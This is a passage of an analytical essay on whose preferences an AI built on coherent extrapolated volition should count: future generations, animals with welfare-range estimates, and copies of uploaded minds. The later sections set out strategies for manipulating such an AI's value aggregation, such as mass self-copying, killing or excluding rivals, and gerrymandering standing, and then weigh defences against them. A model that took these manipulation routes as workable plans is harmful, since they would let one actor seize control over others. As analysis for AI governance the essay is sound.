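It also leads to a broader conclusion than Arbital's. If the AI takes its list of people at midnight, it counts a baby born at 11 p.m. but not one born at 1 a.m., although both will be present for the same future. The same goes for babies born next year or next century.

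### How many future people there could be

Suppose 80 billion people are still to be born, which would take only about six centuries at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year. With equal weight for everyone, the 8 billion now living would have

$$\frac{8}{8 + 80} \approx 9\%$$

of the say. Baum cites estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for on the order of a few billion years. One billion years of births at the present rate would reduce the living to about one part in 16 million.

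With shares like these, whoever states future people's preferences decides nearly every outcome. In the 80-billion case, everyone alive could want the same thing and still be outvoted ten to one by a proxy's guess about people who can't correct it. Even a small error in that guess could outweigh the preferences of everyone alive.

Leaving future people out is risky. Baum warns that an AI that counted only the present generation could use up nonrenewable resources and pollute ecosystems for that generation's benefit, leaving later generations to struggle with the consequences.

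### When the decision changes who exists

The list of future people isn't fixed, which adds to the problem of their numbers. Suppose the AI has to choose between two policies. Policy X leads to a future with 10 billion people who have grown up with X and favour it. Policy Y leads to a different 20 billion people who favour Y.

If the AI counts everyone who will exist, it can't tell whom to count until it knows which policy it will choose. Suppose policy X would lead to 10 billion future people, all in favour of X, and policy Y would lead to 20 billion, all in favour of Y. Whichever policy the AI plans to choose then has unanimous support. Counting people alive now as well doesn't fix this. Even if all 8 billion of them favoured X, an AI planning to choose Y would find 20 billion votes for Y and 8 billion against.

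The AI could instead count everyone who might exist under either policy. Y then wins by 20 billion to 10 billion, but only because it produces more people. A third policy that led to a trillion people who liked it would beat both. Designers who can influence how many people are born, or what those people grow up to like, could get almost any result from this count.

Philosophers have faced the same difficulty in comparing outcomes with different populations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that who exists depends on small details of timing, since a child conceived a month later would be a different person. A large policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a few generations the X and Y populations may have no members in common. The main views about such cases concern how well people's lives go, and they disagree about X and Y.

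On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of wellbeing. Suppose 10 billion people would each have a wellbeing of 8 under X, and 20 billion would each have 5 under Y. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so Y is better, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in X. On the average view, X is better because its average is 8 rather than 5. If the AI looked only at whether people got the policy they favoured, X and Y would tie on the average view, because everyone who exists under either policy favours it. Y would still be better on the total view because it satisfies twice as many people.

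Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Nobody in the X population would have been better off under Y, because they would never have existed, and the same applies to the Y population under X. On the simplest version of the view, the comparison therefore excludes future people, and the living decide. That supports CEV's starting list. It also implies that if the living chose a policy that left their distant descendants with lives barely worth living, the policy wouldn't be worse for any of those descendants, which many people find very hard to accept.

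Giving each person equal weight doesn't determine which of these views to use, so someone has to choose one before the AI can define equal weighting for future people.

Baum describes a case in which the outcome might depend entirely on whom the AI counts. Polls find that most Americans oppose a range of technologies for enhancing people, and humanity's extrapolated wishes might be to stay human. If so, posthumans, the technologically enhanced successors of humans, might come to exist only if the AI counted their wish to exist from the start and balanced it against our wish to stay as we are. But it is odd to weigh the wishes of beings who will never have any if the decision goes against them, and the same method would also count every imaginable creature that would be glad to exist.

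The problem is milder for some decisions. The 10 billion and the 20 billion disagree about X and Y, but presumably both would want breathable air, and neither would want a plague or a nuclear war. An AI could give weight to preferences that nearly every plausible future population shares, without first working out which population will exist. This would protect future people from a ruined planet, but it wouldn't settle how many of them there should be or what kind of civilisation they should live in.

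### Substitutes for future votes

Nobody can poll or observe people who don't exist, so Baum concludes that measuring their preferences requires a proxy, someone available who describes what they would want. He thinks the questions this raises, such as whom to appoint and how to find out the proxy's view, are difficult but familiar. They are harder to answer for future people than for children. Kleinfeld and Sachs trust a mother with her son's vote because she loves him, sees him every day and knows what he needs, and nobody has that relationship with a person who will be born in 2400. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't overrule them. This limits how much harm or good a proxy can do.

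Reserved seats give proxies actual votes, but only a fixed number of them. Suppose a chamber has 100 members, ten of whom must speak for future people. If the ten vote together, they win whenever at least 41 of the other 90 agree with them. So they can swing close decisions but can't impose anything on a united majority. Their share of the votes stays the same whether the future holds 80 billion people or 80 trillion. But this means individuals don't count equally. If 80 billion future people share 10% of the weight and 8 billion living people share 90%, each living person counts 90 times as much as each future one.

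In *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill suggested weighting existing voters by age, with more weight for younger voters because they will live with the consequences for longer. In his illustration, people aged 18 to 27 have six times the voting weight of people aged 68 and over, and the weight falls by one for each ten-year band in between. He estimated that these weights would lower the effective median age of American voters from 55 to 40. The weights needn't be unfair over a lifetime, since everyone who lives long enough passes through all the bands.

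That defence relies on people voting in many elections over a lifetime. If an AI's values are fixed once, a 70-year-old who counts for a sixth as much as a 20-year-old never gets a turn with the larger share. Age weights would also shift influence between countries. According to the United Nations' *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026), 59% of people aged 15 to 24 live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, a share projected to reach 69% by 2050. Even the youngest voters expect to live only another sixty or seventy years, so giving them more weight does little for people born two centuries from now, unless the young also care more about strangers in the far future than older people do.

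MacAskill's later chapter with Tyler John, *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), proposes government research bodies that study long-term trends, and "posterity impact assessments", which would require officials to set out a policy's likely effects on future generations before adopting it. It also proposes assemblies of randomly chosen citizens with a mandate to consider the future, and eventually a legislative chamber for future generations. The research bodies and assessments would make long-term effects harder to overlook, but they give nobody a vote, so they help only if the people deciding care about those effects. The chamber would have real power, but its members would be living people guessing what future people will want, so it would have to be justified in the same way as any other proxy.

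The Japanese economist Saijo and colleagues have tested whether living people choose differently when some of them take on the role of future people, an approach they call Future Design. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues put participants into groups of three, each acting as one generation in a series. A group could take a larger payment or one that was 900 yen smaller. Taking the larger payment reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. Without any special instructions, 28% of groups chose the smaller, sustainable payment. When one of the three members had the job of speaking for later generations, 60% of groups chose it.

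This is a big effect for a small change that gave nobody's vote more weight. But the stakes were a few hundred yen each, the next generation was another group of participants, and the sustainable choice was obvious. The person speaking for the future didn't have to guess what anyone wanted, since more money is better than less. Having someone speak for the future was much less successful in a later version in Dhaka.

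A trial in the Japanese town of Yahaba came closer to a real decision. Some groups of residents drew up plans for 2060 as themselves, while others imagined that they lived in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint plan, and more than half of the agreed measures came from the imaginary future residents. This shows that people in that role can be persuasive, but not that they were right about 2060. By the time anyone can check, the town will have changed partly because of what they chose.

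### Whether the living care enough

Supporters of CEV can reply that none of this is necessary. If counting future people is a good idea, the extrapolated wishes of the living will favour it, just as they could include Szilard. Parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, and many people without children also want humanity to do well. If that concern remains after extrapolation, the AI will act on it, and the designer avoids guessing about absent people and making the circular choice of whom to count.

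Baum doubts that living people's concern for future people is strong enough. Studies typically find that people value future events and future generations less than present ones. He cites a review of 41 studies that estimated discount rates, the yearly percentages by which people mark down future gains and losses, at anywhere from minus 6% to infinity. At 5% a year, a gain to someone 200 years from now counts for about one seventeen-thousandth of the same gain today. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers ask the question, so no single rate deserves much trust. But if each generation of parents cares mainly about its own children, a large loss could easily be passed on to people ten generations away.

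This evidence is about people's current wishes rather than their extrapolated ones. Someone who neglects the future because it is hard to picture might well stop doing so on reflection. On balance, I expect extrapolation would raise most people's concern for their descendants.

But not everyone who gives future people no weight is making a mistake of that kind. Some philosophers still hold, after years of thought, that merely possible people have no claims, and the economist Stephen Marglin considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. If enough extrapolated people agreed with them, the AI could use up what later generations need without overriding the wishes of anyone whose preferences it counts.

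## Counting animals

Farm animals are alive now, so an AI could learn what they like by watching them, which it can't do with future people. Baum imagines robots taking over the care of livestock. Robots already do this work in some places, and more will probably follow because it is dangerous, unpleasant and repetitive. If the robots learn their values only from humans, they will continue the cruelty of factory farming. They might make it worse, since robots that learned from managers would replace farmhands who sometimes feel sorry for the animals. If the robots also learn from the livestock, they may find ways to treat the animals better without producing less meat. Where they can't, they will produce less meat, and in the extreme case they will conclude that the animals should go free.

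"Counting" a hen could mean giving her a vote, so that the robots weigh her preferences alongside people's. It could also mean that the designers give her welfare a fixed weight in the robots' goals, whatever she or anyone else prefers. Or it could mean only that some of the people with votes care about hens.

Giving animals a vote, giving weight to their welfare, and relying on human concern for them lead to different treatment. A dog with a vote might use it to get chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, while an AI that gave weight to the dog's welfare would keep the chocolate away. If animals have to rely on human concern, dogs will probably do very well and pigs won't. Only the vote gives animals standing. A weight for their welfare is a moral view that the designers build in, and giving people equal weights neither requires nor rules out that view.

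### The case for relying on people

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) protects animals only through people. Arbital gives three arguments against extrapolating mammals too.

1. Mammals may not matter in the way their defenders think, and including them from the start could make that error permanent. If they do matter, people's extrapolated volitions will recognise it and act on it.
2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. They could outvote humans and choose a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.
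3. People who care about animals can spend part of their own influence on protecting them. That way, nobody has to fight over whether everyone else must contribute.

According to Arbital, a small minority would probably be enough, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide almost anything else. Suppose that, out of every hundred people, three would each gain 50 units of utility from the end of factory farming. The other 97 would each lose 1 unit, because real meat is slightly nicer than the substitute. The total gain is 150 and the total loss is 97, so the farms close. If the substitute is bad enough that the 97 lose 2 units each, the total loss is 194 and the farms stay open. Neither calculation includes the animals' suffering, which is the same in both cases.

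If people have fixed shares of influence instead, protecting the hens uses up only the three animal lovers' shares. Arbital describes this as reasonable, since programmers trying to be fair have no particular reason to side with the animal lovers.

Arbital concedes that the first two arguments would also justify leaving out every human except the contributors. It also asks why the contributors' veto couldn't make it safe to include animals, and then relies on the fact that mammals can't withdraw their support or get angry. So the case for treating mammals differently from human strangers depends on keeping the peace among humans. But Arbital includes babies and uncontacted tribes to avoid being a jerk, even though they can't threaten the peace either.

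### Moret's sentientist alternative

The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks it is also jerkish to leave out powerless animals. Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), extrapolates the volitions of all beings that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any digital minds that turn out to be sentient. Future beings join the process when they come into existence.

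Moret compares ordinary CEV to two proposals that almost everyone would reject: extrapolating the volition of only the chief executive of the company that built the AI, or of only men. The executive or the men might, on reflection, care about everyone else as much as about themselves, but it would be wrong to gamble on that when the AI could include everyone.

CEV relies on humans to care about animals, just as a men-only CEV would rely on men to care about women. Moret thinks this is riskier for animals. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already cause farm animals immense suffering for taste. If men had treated women the way factory farms treat pigs, we would trust a men-only CEV even less than we do now.

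Moret also worries that a civilisation guided by CEV could spread wildlife to other planets because people find nature beautiful, or run detailed simulations full of suffering animals. The resulting suffering could vastly exceed all the suffering that has happened on Earth. Wild animals are especially at risk because they keep breeding without anyone's help, whereas people in such conditions would resist or stop having children. Under SCEV, the victims' wishes would count as soon as the victims existed, and Moret expects those wishes to prevent almost any such disaster.

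Moret also answers Arbital's arguments. Moret thinks we should include any being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because excluding it risks harming someone who matters. As for terrible preferences, a predator's wish to hunt would have to compete with its victims' wishes not to suffer, which are probably among the strongest any being can have. Animals' claim to be included is also no weaker because powerful people don't care about them. If people had made this choice centuries ago by asking whom it was socially acceptable to ignore, they would have left out many powerless humans. Moret also doesn't think simplicity is a good reason to include only humans, since including only one person would be even simpler.

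The comparison with babies seems right. If Arbital includes babies because they are powerless and will live with the results, it is hard to see why a pig's claim should count for nothing. The reply about uncertainty is weaker, because if shrimp turn out to feel nothing, any influence they have is taken from beings that do feel. The reply about predators works if the AI adds up wishes, since one spider eats a great many insects. But the insects' wishes might then favor abolishing predation altogether, which many people who love wild places would consider a catastrophe.

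Extrapolation is also much less faithful for a shrimp than for a person. Someone who knew more and thought longer would usually still be recognisable as the same person. A shrimp that could reflect on the future of the planet would get nearly all its opinions from whoever designed the upgrade. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions unaided either. That is true, but a person, unlike a shrimp, starts with opinions about politics, family and how to live.

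Moret claims that we would have very strong reasons to choose SCEV over CEV if we could implement either one successfully. Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build SCEV, because people who prefer ordinary CEV might fight back in ways that leave animals worse off. An attempt that narrowly failed could also be dreadful, for example if an AI valued digital minds enough to create huge numbers of them but failed to detect their suffering.

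### One vote for each animal

Giving every farmed animal an equal vote would leave humans with almost no say. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that 24 billion chickens are alive on farms at any one time. There are also about a billion pigs. Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, uses an estimate of 230 billion farmed shrimp for 2020. With 8.2 billion people, and leaving out tens of billions of farmed fish, humans would have

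$$\frac{8.2}{8.2 + 1 + 24 + 230} \approx 3\%$$

of the votes. Shrimp would have 87%.

Counting wild animals would reduce humans' share even further. Grilo's figures include $10^{21}$ nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil and almost everywhere else, which is more than a hundred billion for each person. Whoever decides which animals count as sentient would therefore decide whose preferences control the result.

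### Weighting animals by how much they can feel

A common response is to give animals less weight if they can feel less. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to estimate how much less in its Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The project estimated animals' welfare ranges, meaning the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in, on a scale where a human's range is 1.

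Nobody can measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the team worked indirectly:

1. They assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences.
2. They considered what such experiences are for. Pain and pleasure seem to help animals learn, compare options and notice what matters.
3. They listed about a hundred traits that might indicate how developed these functions are, and searched the literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species. One trait is reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing something that no longer earns a reward and switches to something else.
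4. They turned the results into welfare ranges using several models, which they then combined.
5. They adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient, and for the possibility that some animals experience more per second than humans do.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities published online estimates of 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. The project's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Fischer, calls its results tentative and gives averages of 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.27 for shrimp. Fischer now endorses only the book's figures.

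A range of 0.332 means that a chicken's best and worst moments are about a third as intense as a human's, not that three chickens are worth one person. In one of Rethink Priorities' illustrations, the range for chickens is 0.1, and moving hens out of cages takes them from half as badly off as they could be to a quarter. Each hen gains 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of a healthy human year for every year she lives in the better system, so forty hens gain as much in a year as one person gains from an extra year of healthy life. With the book's figure of 0.40, ten hens gain that much.

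The project also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. This is equal weighting in Bentham's sense, and it doesn't discount the hen's welfare because of her species. If an AI could already measure her pain on the same scale as a person's, multiplying it by 0.40 would discount it twice. The welfare range is useful when the AI knows only that her pain is halfway to the worst she can feel and has to convert that to the human scale.

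Multiplying each population by its welfare range roughly indicates how much it could influence a sum of welfare. The last row of the table uses Grilo's preferred ranges, which combine the 2023 estimates with each species' number of neurons.

| Weight per animal | Humans | Pigs | Chickens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 3% | 0.4% | 9% | 87% |
| 2024 book | 10% | 0.5% | 12% | 77% |
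| 2023 estimates | 34% | 2% | 33% | 30% |
| Grilo's ranges | 91% | 0.6% | 8% | 0.4% |

Humans have between a tenth and nine tenths of the total weight, depending on which set of welfare ranges the AI uses. Most of the difference comes from shrimp, whose estimate rose almost ninefold between 2023 and 2024. The three sets of estimates don't cover the full uncertainty. In the 2023 figures, the estimate for shrimp runs from 0 at the 5th percentile to 1.149 at the 95th, and the higher value would make a shrimp's feelings more intense than a person's. Humans would have over 99% of the weight if all three species were at their 5th percentiles, and about 3% if all three were at their 95th, roughly the same as if each human and animal had one vote.

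### Doubts about the estimates

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that one of the main models mostly counts how many of 48 traits a species has, so a species can score low because few scientists have studied it. The model also treats traits as present or absent, so "social" means the same for a shrimp as for a bonobo. A list of 5,000 narrower traits would probably favour cleverer animals. It also isn't obvious that the traits should be added together. If some of them multiply each other's effects, the ranges could be completely different.

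Fischer agreed with all of these limitations and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. But correcting the limitations wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates. Filling gaps in the research would raise the figures for some animals, such as fish and flies, while measuring traits by degree would lower others. Fischer also thinks hedonism makes small differences between species likely to begin with, because human cleverness may add variety to our experiences without making them more intense. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer still defends the broader claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours.

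People who reject hedonism may want lower figures for animals. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that rejecting hedonism would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. But if the book's ranges were all ten times smaller, the human share of the vote would rise from 10% to about 53%. In a reply to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Fischer says that people who reject the project's moral assumptions shouldn't use its numbers as moral weights, though those who think pleasure and pain are one part of welfare can start from them and adjust.

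Grilo has a different complaint, that the method can't produce very small welfare ranges. One of the models gives 37 traits equal weight, and a species that probably lacks a trait still gets a little credit for it. Even that little credit for a single trait puts the welfare range at about 0.003, before adjusting for the probability of sentience, however simple the organism is. Applied to nematodes, the method implies that at least 400 million times as much welfare is at stake for them as for all humans.

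Fischer replied that the team never meant the models to be used for organisms that are extremely unlikely to be sentient, though it has no precise cutoff for "extremely unlikely". That is a fair defence of a tool for comparing hens with carp. But an AI that gives weight to all sentient beings needs some rule for nematodes, and these welfare ranges can't be used to set one. The ranges seem good enough to show that farm animals' pain should count for something, but nowhere near good enough to determine how much control over the future those animals should have.

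### Asking an animal what it wants

An AI that gives hens a vote has to find out what they prefer, which it can learn from their choices. In 2000, Danbury and colleagues offered chickens two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate. This is fairly good evidence that lameness hurts and that the birds want the pain to stop.

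Experimenters measure how strongly an animal wants something by making the animal work to get it. Mason and colleagues (2001) let farmed mink reach various resources by pushing through weighted doors. The mink worked hardest for a pool to swim in, and losing access to the pool raised their stress hormones, much as going without food did. An AI could use results like these to estimate a rough cardinal utility for each mink, with food as the standard of comparison.

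Data on a mink that has lost access to a pool can't show whether it misses the pool more than a child would miss a playground. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If one animal has twice as much stress hormone as another, it may feel worse, or its body may produce more of the hormone for the same feeling. Comparisons therefore need an assumption about how similar the animals are, which is much safer for two hens than for a hen and a person.

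Choices also depend on experience. In the 1970s, Marian Dawkins offered hens from battery cages a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. The hens at first tended to choose the cage, but came to prefer the run after spending some time in it. An AI that recorded only their first choice would have counted them as preferring cages.

A human proxy could have told the AI that these hens had never been outside. Proxies can also consider things that hens can't, such as the risk of disease in an outdoor flock or whether farmers should breed birds whose bones break less easily.

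But people misjudge what animals want. In 1965, a British government committee recommended against fine wire floors in hens' cages because they looked uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended. Baum argues that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret behaviour or brain scans.

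Proxies also have interests of their own. A mother who votes for her son usually wants him to do well, but a farmer who votes for a hen makes money from her eggs. An animal-rights campaigner doesn't have that financial conflict, but might vote to end egg farming whatever the hens' own choices suggest. It would be safer to use choice experiments for anything an animal can try for itself, and proxies only for the rest.

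### How language models treat animals

Today's AI systems express attitudes to animals, mostly learned from human writing, though they don't give animals a vote. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested language models on about a thousand statements that treat animals as mattering less because of their species. The models were good at recognising such statements but rarely condemned them. On questionnaires, they scored slightly lower than people on prejudice against animals. But when they had to choose between saving one human and several animals, they chose the human more often than people did.

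The models also tended to refuse to write text that normalised harming animals such as dogs, while accepting similar requests about farmed animals. Baum feared this pattern in farm robots, and it is roughly what one would expect from systems that learn from people who keep dogs and eat pigs. But species was not the only factor, since the models tended to favour an animal over a human when the researchers described the animal as having greater mental capacities. Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, so the scores may be out of date.

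Developers' published rules leave largely open how much animals should count. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the many things for the model to weigh, but doesn't assign them a numerical weight. OpenAI's Model Spec starts from the company's mission to benefit all of humanity, which on its face covers animals only through the people who care about them. Under either document, how much a hen's suffering counts against a customer's wish for cheap eggs depends mostly on what the model learned in training.

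## Gaining weight by changing the population

If every hen had a vote, a farmer could create votes by hatching more hens. Any rule that gives individuals equal weight has the same problem. A group of $n$ out of $N$ individuals has $n/N$ of the total weight, so it can gain weight by adding members or getting rid of opponents, without changing anyone's mind.

If Xannon, Yancy and Zaire equally share the pie they found, each gets a third. But if Zaire could split into two people, there would be four claimants with a quarter each. The two could then merge back into one Zaire with half the pie.

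### A trillion copies

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, told a story about someone using this trick on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It is 2045, and the Singularity Institute will start CEV in a week. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can't build a competing AI in time, but he can scan his own brain and turn it into software, known as an upload. If uploads count as human, a trillion copies of him would leave the 8.2 billion other people with

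$$\frac{8.2}{8.2 + 1000} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the weight.

Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but he can fit a trillion identical copies because they compress to little more than the size of one. He worries that the AI might treat identical copies as one person, so he gives each a unique experience before adding it to the archive. If an upload takes up a million gigabytes and he has room for 300 uploads, each copy can have about 300 kilobytes of unique data, roughly as much text as a short novel.

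Extrapolation may not solve the problem. Some readers hoped it would, since a wiser Dr. Evil might regret what he had done, but he could also have a damaged brain and stay evil however long he reflected. Requiring broad agreement doesn't help, because the copies agree with each other and make up 99% of the total.

Another reader expected the copies to fight over which of them would rule. Such a fight would frustrate a Dr. Evil who wants to be the ruler himself, but not one who wants everybody to follow his religion. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how copies could stay united. They start with the same motives, and they could consent to deletion after a short time, before their values drift apart. Fresh copies of the same saved mind would then replace them.

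One reader accepted the result, replying that if most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become important to give him what he wants. This is hard to believe if the copies are archived files, which experience nothing, but more plausible if they are running. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once.

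### How fast a minority can take over

Population growth has always shifted influence between groups, but slowly. Suppose a group starts as 1% of a population and keeps doubling, while the other 99% neither grow nor shrink. After seven doublings it is 128 times its original size, and its share is

$$\frac{128}{128 + 99} \approx 56\%.$$

| Doublings | Group's share | Time at one doubling every 20 years | Time at one doubling a day |
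|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 3 | 7% | 60 years | 3 days |
| 5 | 24% | 100 years | 5 days |
| 7 | 56% | 140 years | 1 week |
| 10 | 91% | 200 years | 10 days |

A group that doubles every 20 years grows by about 3.5% a year, faster than the world's population ever has. It would still take 140 years to reach a majority, which gives everyone else time to respond, and many of the group's great-grandchildren would disagree with their ancestors. A group that doubles every day would have a majority within a week, possibly before anyone had agreed on a response.

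Computer hardware would limit how fast uploads could multiply if they had to run. Shulman thinks they might still outnumber humans quickly, and cites economic models in which uploads double the size of the economy every few weeks or less. If their numbers doubled every two weeks, they would grow 128-fold in 14 weeks. The copies in Dr. Evil's archive need only storage, so the hardware needed to run uploads wouldn't limit their number.

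### Killing, excluding and breeding

A reader of Dai's story noticed that Dr. Evil could more easily have killed everyone who disagreed with him. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) classifies such manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they change the rules (design) or the people the rules apply to (implementation).

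| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any interference with the count, such as hacking it, as a change to the design. Measurement also covers lying about one's preferences and persuading others to change theirs, but neither alters who is in the population.

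People have manipulated standing in most of these ways before. American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia have matched their own interests, as they did earlier for Alaska and Hawaii. White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, used violence to stop Black Americans from voting. Many countries have forcibly sterilised people to limit the size of certain groups, and Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority.

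Past killings would affect an AI's values even if nobody killed anyone in order to influence it. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity, perhaps a large majority in the Americas. Nobody can say exactly how much larger, partly because imported diseases might have killed huge numbers anyway. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an AI that counts only the living probably gives both less weight than it otherwise would. Baum describes this as "might makes right".

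Baum also imagines two countries, one that invests in AI research and one that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows only the survivors' values. States have little reason to do this over an ordinary AI, but they might be tempted to do it over a superintelligence. An attacker could also miscalculate. For decades, governments considered waging nuclear war before anyone discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which could devastate the attacker's own country too.

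A rule that counts only the living gives no grounds for condemning the attack, because the victims no longer have standing and the AI correctly measures and adds up the survivors' values. The law usually forbids killing, but an authoritarian government can change it. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for manipulation. They can't get it from society's aggregated values, because the standard they choose helps determine those values.

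For the same reason, a defence against Dr. Evil has to be in place before the AI counts anyone. One reader proposed that if anyone made a trillion copies of themselves, the AI should threaten to delete them all. Dai asked whose values would justify carrying out the threat once Dr. Evil had 99% of the weight. Another reader proposed that the AI first extrapolate the values of a small group of moral philosophers, who would then set the weights for everyone else. A critic asked who would choose the philosophers.

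### A cut-off date

The simplest defence is to count only people who existed before a certain date. If the date falls before anyone could make uploads, Dr. Evil has one vote like everybody else. Announcing a future date would be much worse, because people could multiply before it arrived. One reader suggested running CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards, but admitted that people would suspect the story about Dr. Evil was a cover for something sinister.

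Dai asked how to justify any particular date. If it is unfair for Dr. Evil to gain weight by multiplying, why is it fair to give more weight to groups that grew between 1900 and 2000? In 1950, about 22% of the world's people lived in Europe and 9% in Africa. Today the figures are roughly 9% and 19%. Weighting the two regions by their 1950 shares would make each European today count about five times as much as each African. 1950 is not a neutral baseline either, since those shares also came from earlier growth, migration and conquest.

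One answer is that children differ from copies, because raising a child takes many years and a lot of money, and parents can't choose what their child will want as an adult. Hardly anybody has had children to influence an AI, either. Most past population growth is therefore different from Dr. Evil's, but this doesn't excuse the killing and forced sterilisation. A recent cutoff date leaves in place what people gained by those methods. An early one takes weight away from living people because their grandparents had large families, which also seems unfair. A date shortly before copying becomes possible looks like the least bad choice, since it stops people from gaining weight by copying without penalising anyone alive for their ancestry.

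A cut-off date removes the incentive to kill only if the victims stay on the list and the AI extrapolates their preferences from whatever records survive. A cut-off date also suits an AI that consults humanity only once. If the AI keeps asking people what they want, the list will eventually consist mostly of the dead, and everyone born after the date will have no say.

### One vote for each family of copies

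Another defence is to let copies share a vote. Each person gets one vote at birth. If they upload themselves, the upload and the biological original share it, and so do any further copies. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil would each have a trillionth of a vote, so he would gain nothing by making them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, similarly suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, societies might require them to share their voting power with their duplicates, to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

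This solves Dai's problem almost exactly, but it becomes less fair as copies diverge. Suppose a woman makes nine copies of herself. Fifty years later, the ten have different jobs, friends and politics, yet each has only a tenth of a vote. Identical twins begin as one embryo, and we don't think they should have half a vote each. The rule could give copies full votes once they are as different as twins, but then anyone could gain votes by copying themselves and waiting for the copies to diverge.

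If copies split one person's vote, someone could also steal a rival's brain scan and make 99 copies altered to agree with the thief, leaving the rival with only a hundredth of their original vote. Designers could deny a share to copies made without consent, but those copies didn't choose to exist, and some of them might be victims too.

The rule also doesn't cover new minds that aren't copies of anyone, so someone could create a million different artificial people, all designed to share the same politics. Preventing this would require withholding the vote from any new mind unless making it was about as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child.

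### Weighting minds by difference or computing time

The AI could weight minds by how much they differ from one another, instead of tracing where they came from. Dr. Evil's copies are nearly identical, so together they would count for only slightly more than one person. Near-duplicate answers in an AI's training data raise the same issue on a small scale.

But ordinary people also resemble each other. Suppose 90 people in a town think alike, while the other ten each think unlike anyone else. If every distinct outlook counts once, the 90 share one vote out of eleven, about 9%. One of Dai's readers worried that insane people would have enormous weight, while the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. An AI could instead discount only minds that are more alike than any two natural humans. That would protect the 90 townspeople and force Dr. Evil to store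 far more information for each copy, though with enough storage he could still gain weight by copying himself.

A more technical version weights each mind by how much information it takes to pick it out. Picking one copy from an archive of a trillion takes about 40 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If each extra bit halves a mind's weight, the copies together have

$$10^{12} \times 2^{-40} \approx 0.9$$

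of the weight that one upload would have on its own. However, the same formula rewards people for becoming simpler. Someone who could describe their mind in ten fewer bits would count 1,024 times as much, and one reader worried that people would gamble with their sanity to get there.

Weighting minds by computing time would also give the archived copies no weight, because they never run, and it would stop people from gaining influence by running huge numbers of uploads very slowly. But it would give more weight to whoever can afford more computers. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, 8.2 million uploads would have as much weight as everyone alive. The reader who proposed this weighting hoped that humanity's extrapolated wishes might make computing power per person more equal. That would require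 the AI to decide who counts as a person, which the weighting was supposed to avoid.

### Counting possible minds

Creating a copy adds no weight if the AI already counts every human mind that could exist. One reader thought this would defeat Dr. Evil completely, because his trillion copies are a tiny fraction of all the people who could have been born.

Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of "human" that covered possible minds as well as actual ones. It could start from a typical human mind and count everything within a certain distance of it. The result would depend entirely on which mind the designers chose as typical, so they might as well use their own values directly. They could try to be neutral by averaging all existing minds, but a trillion of those belong to Dr. Evil, so the average would be almost identical to his.

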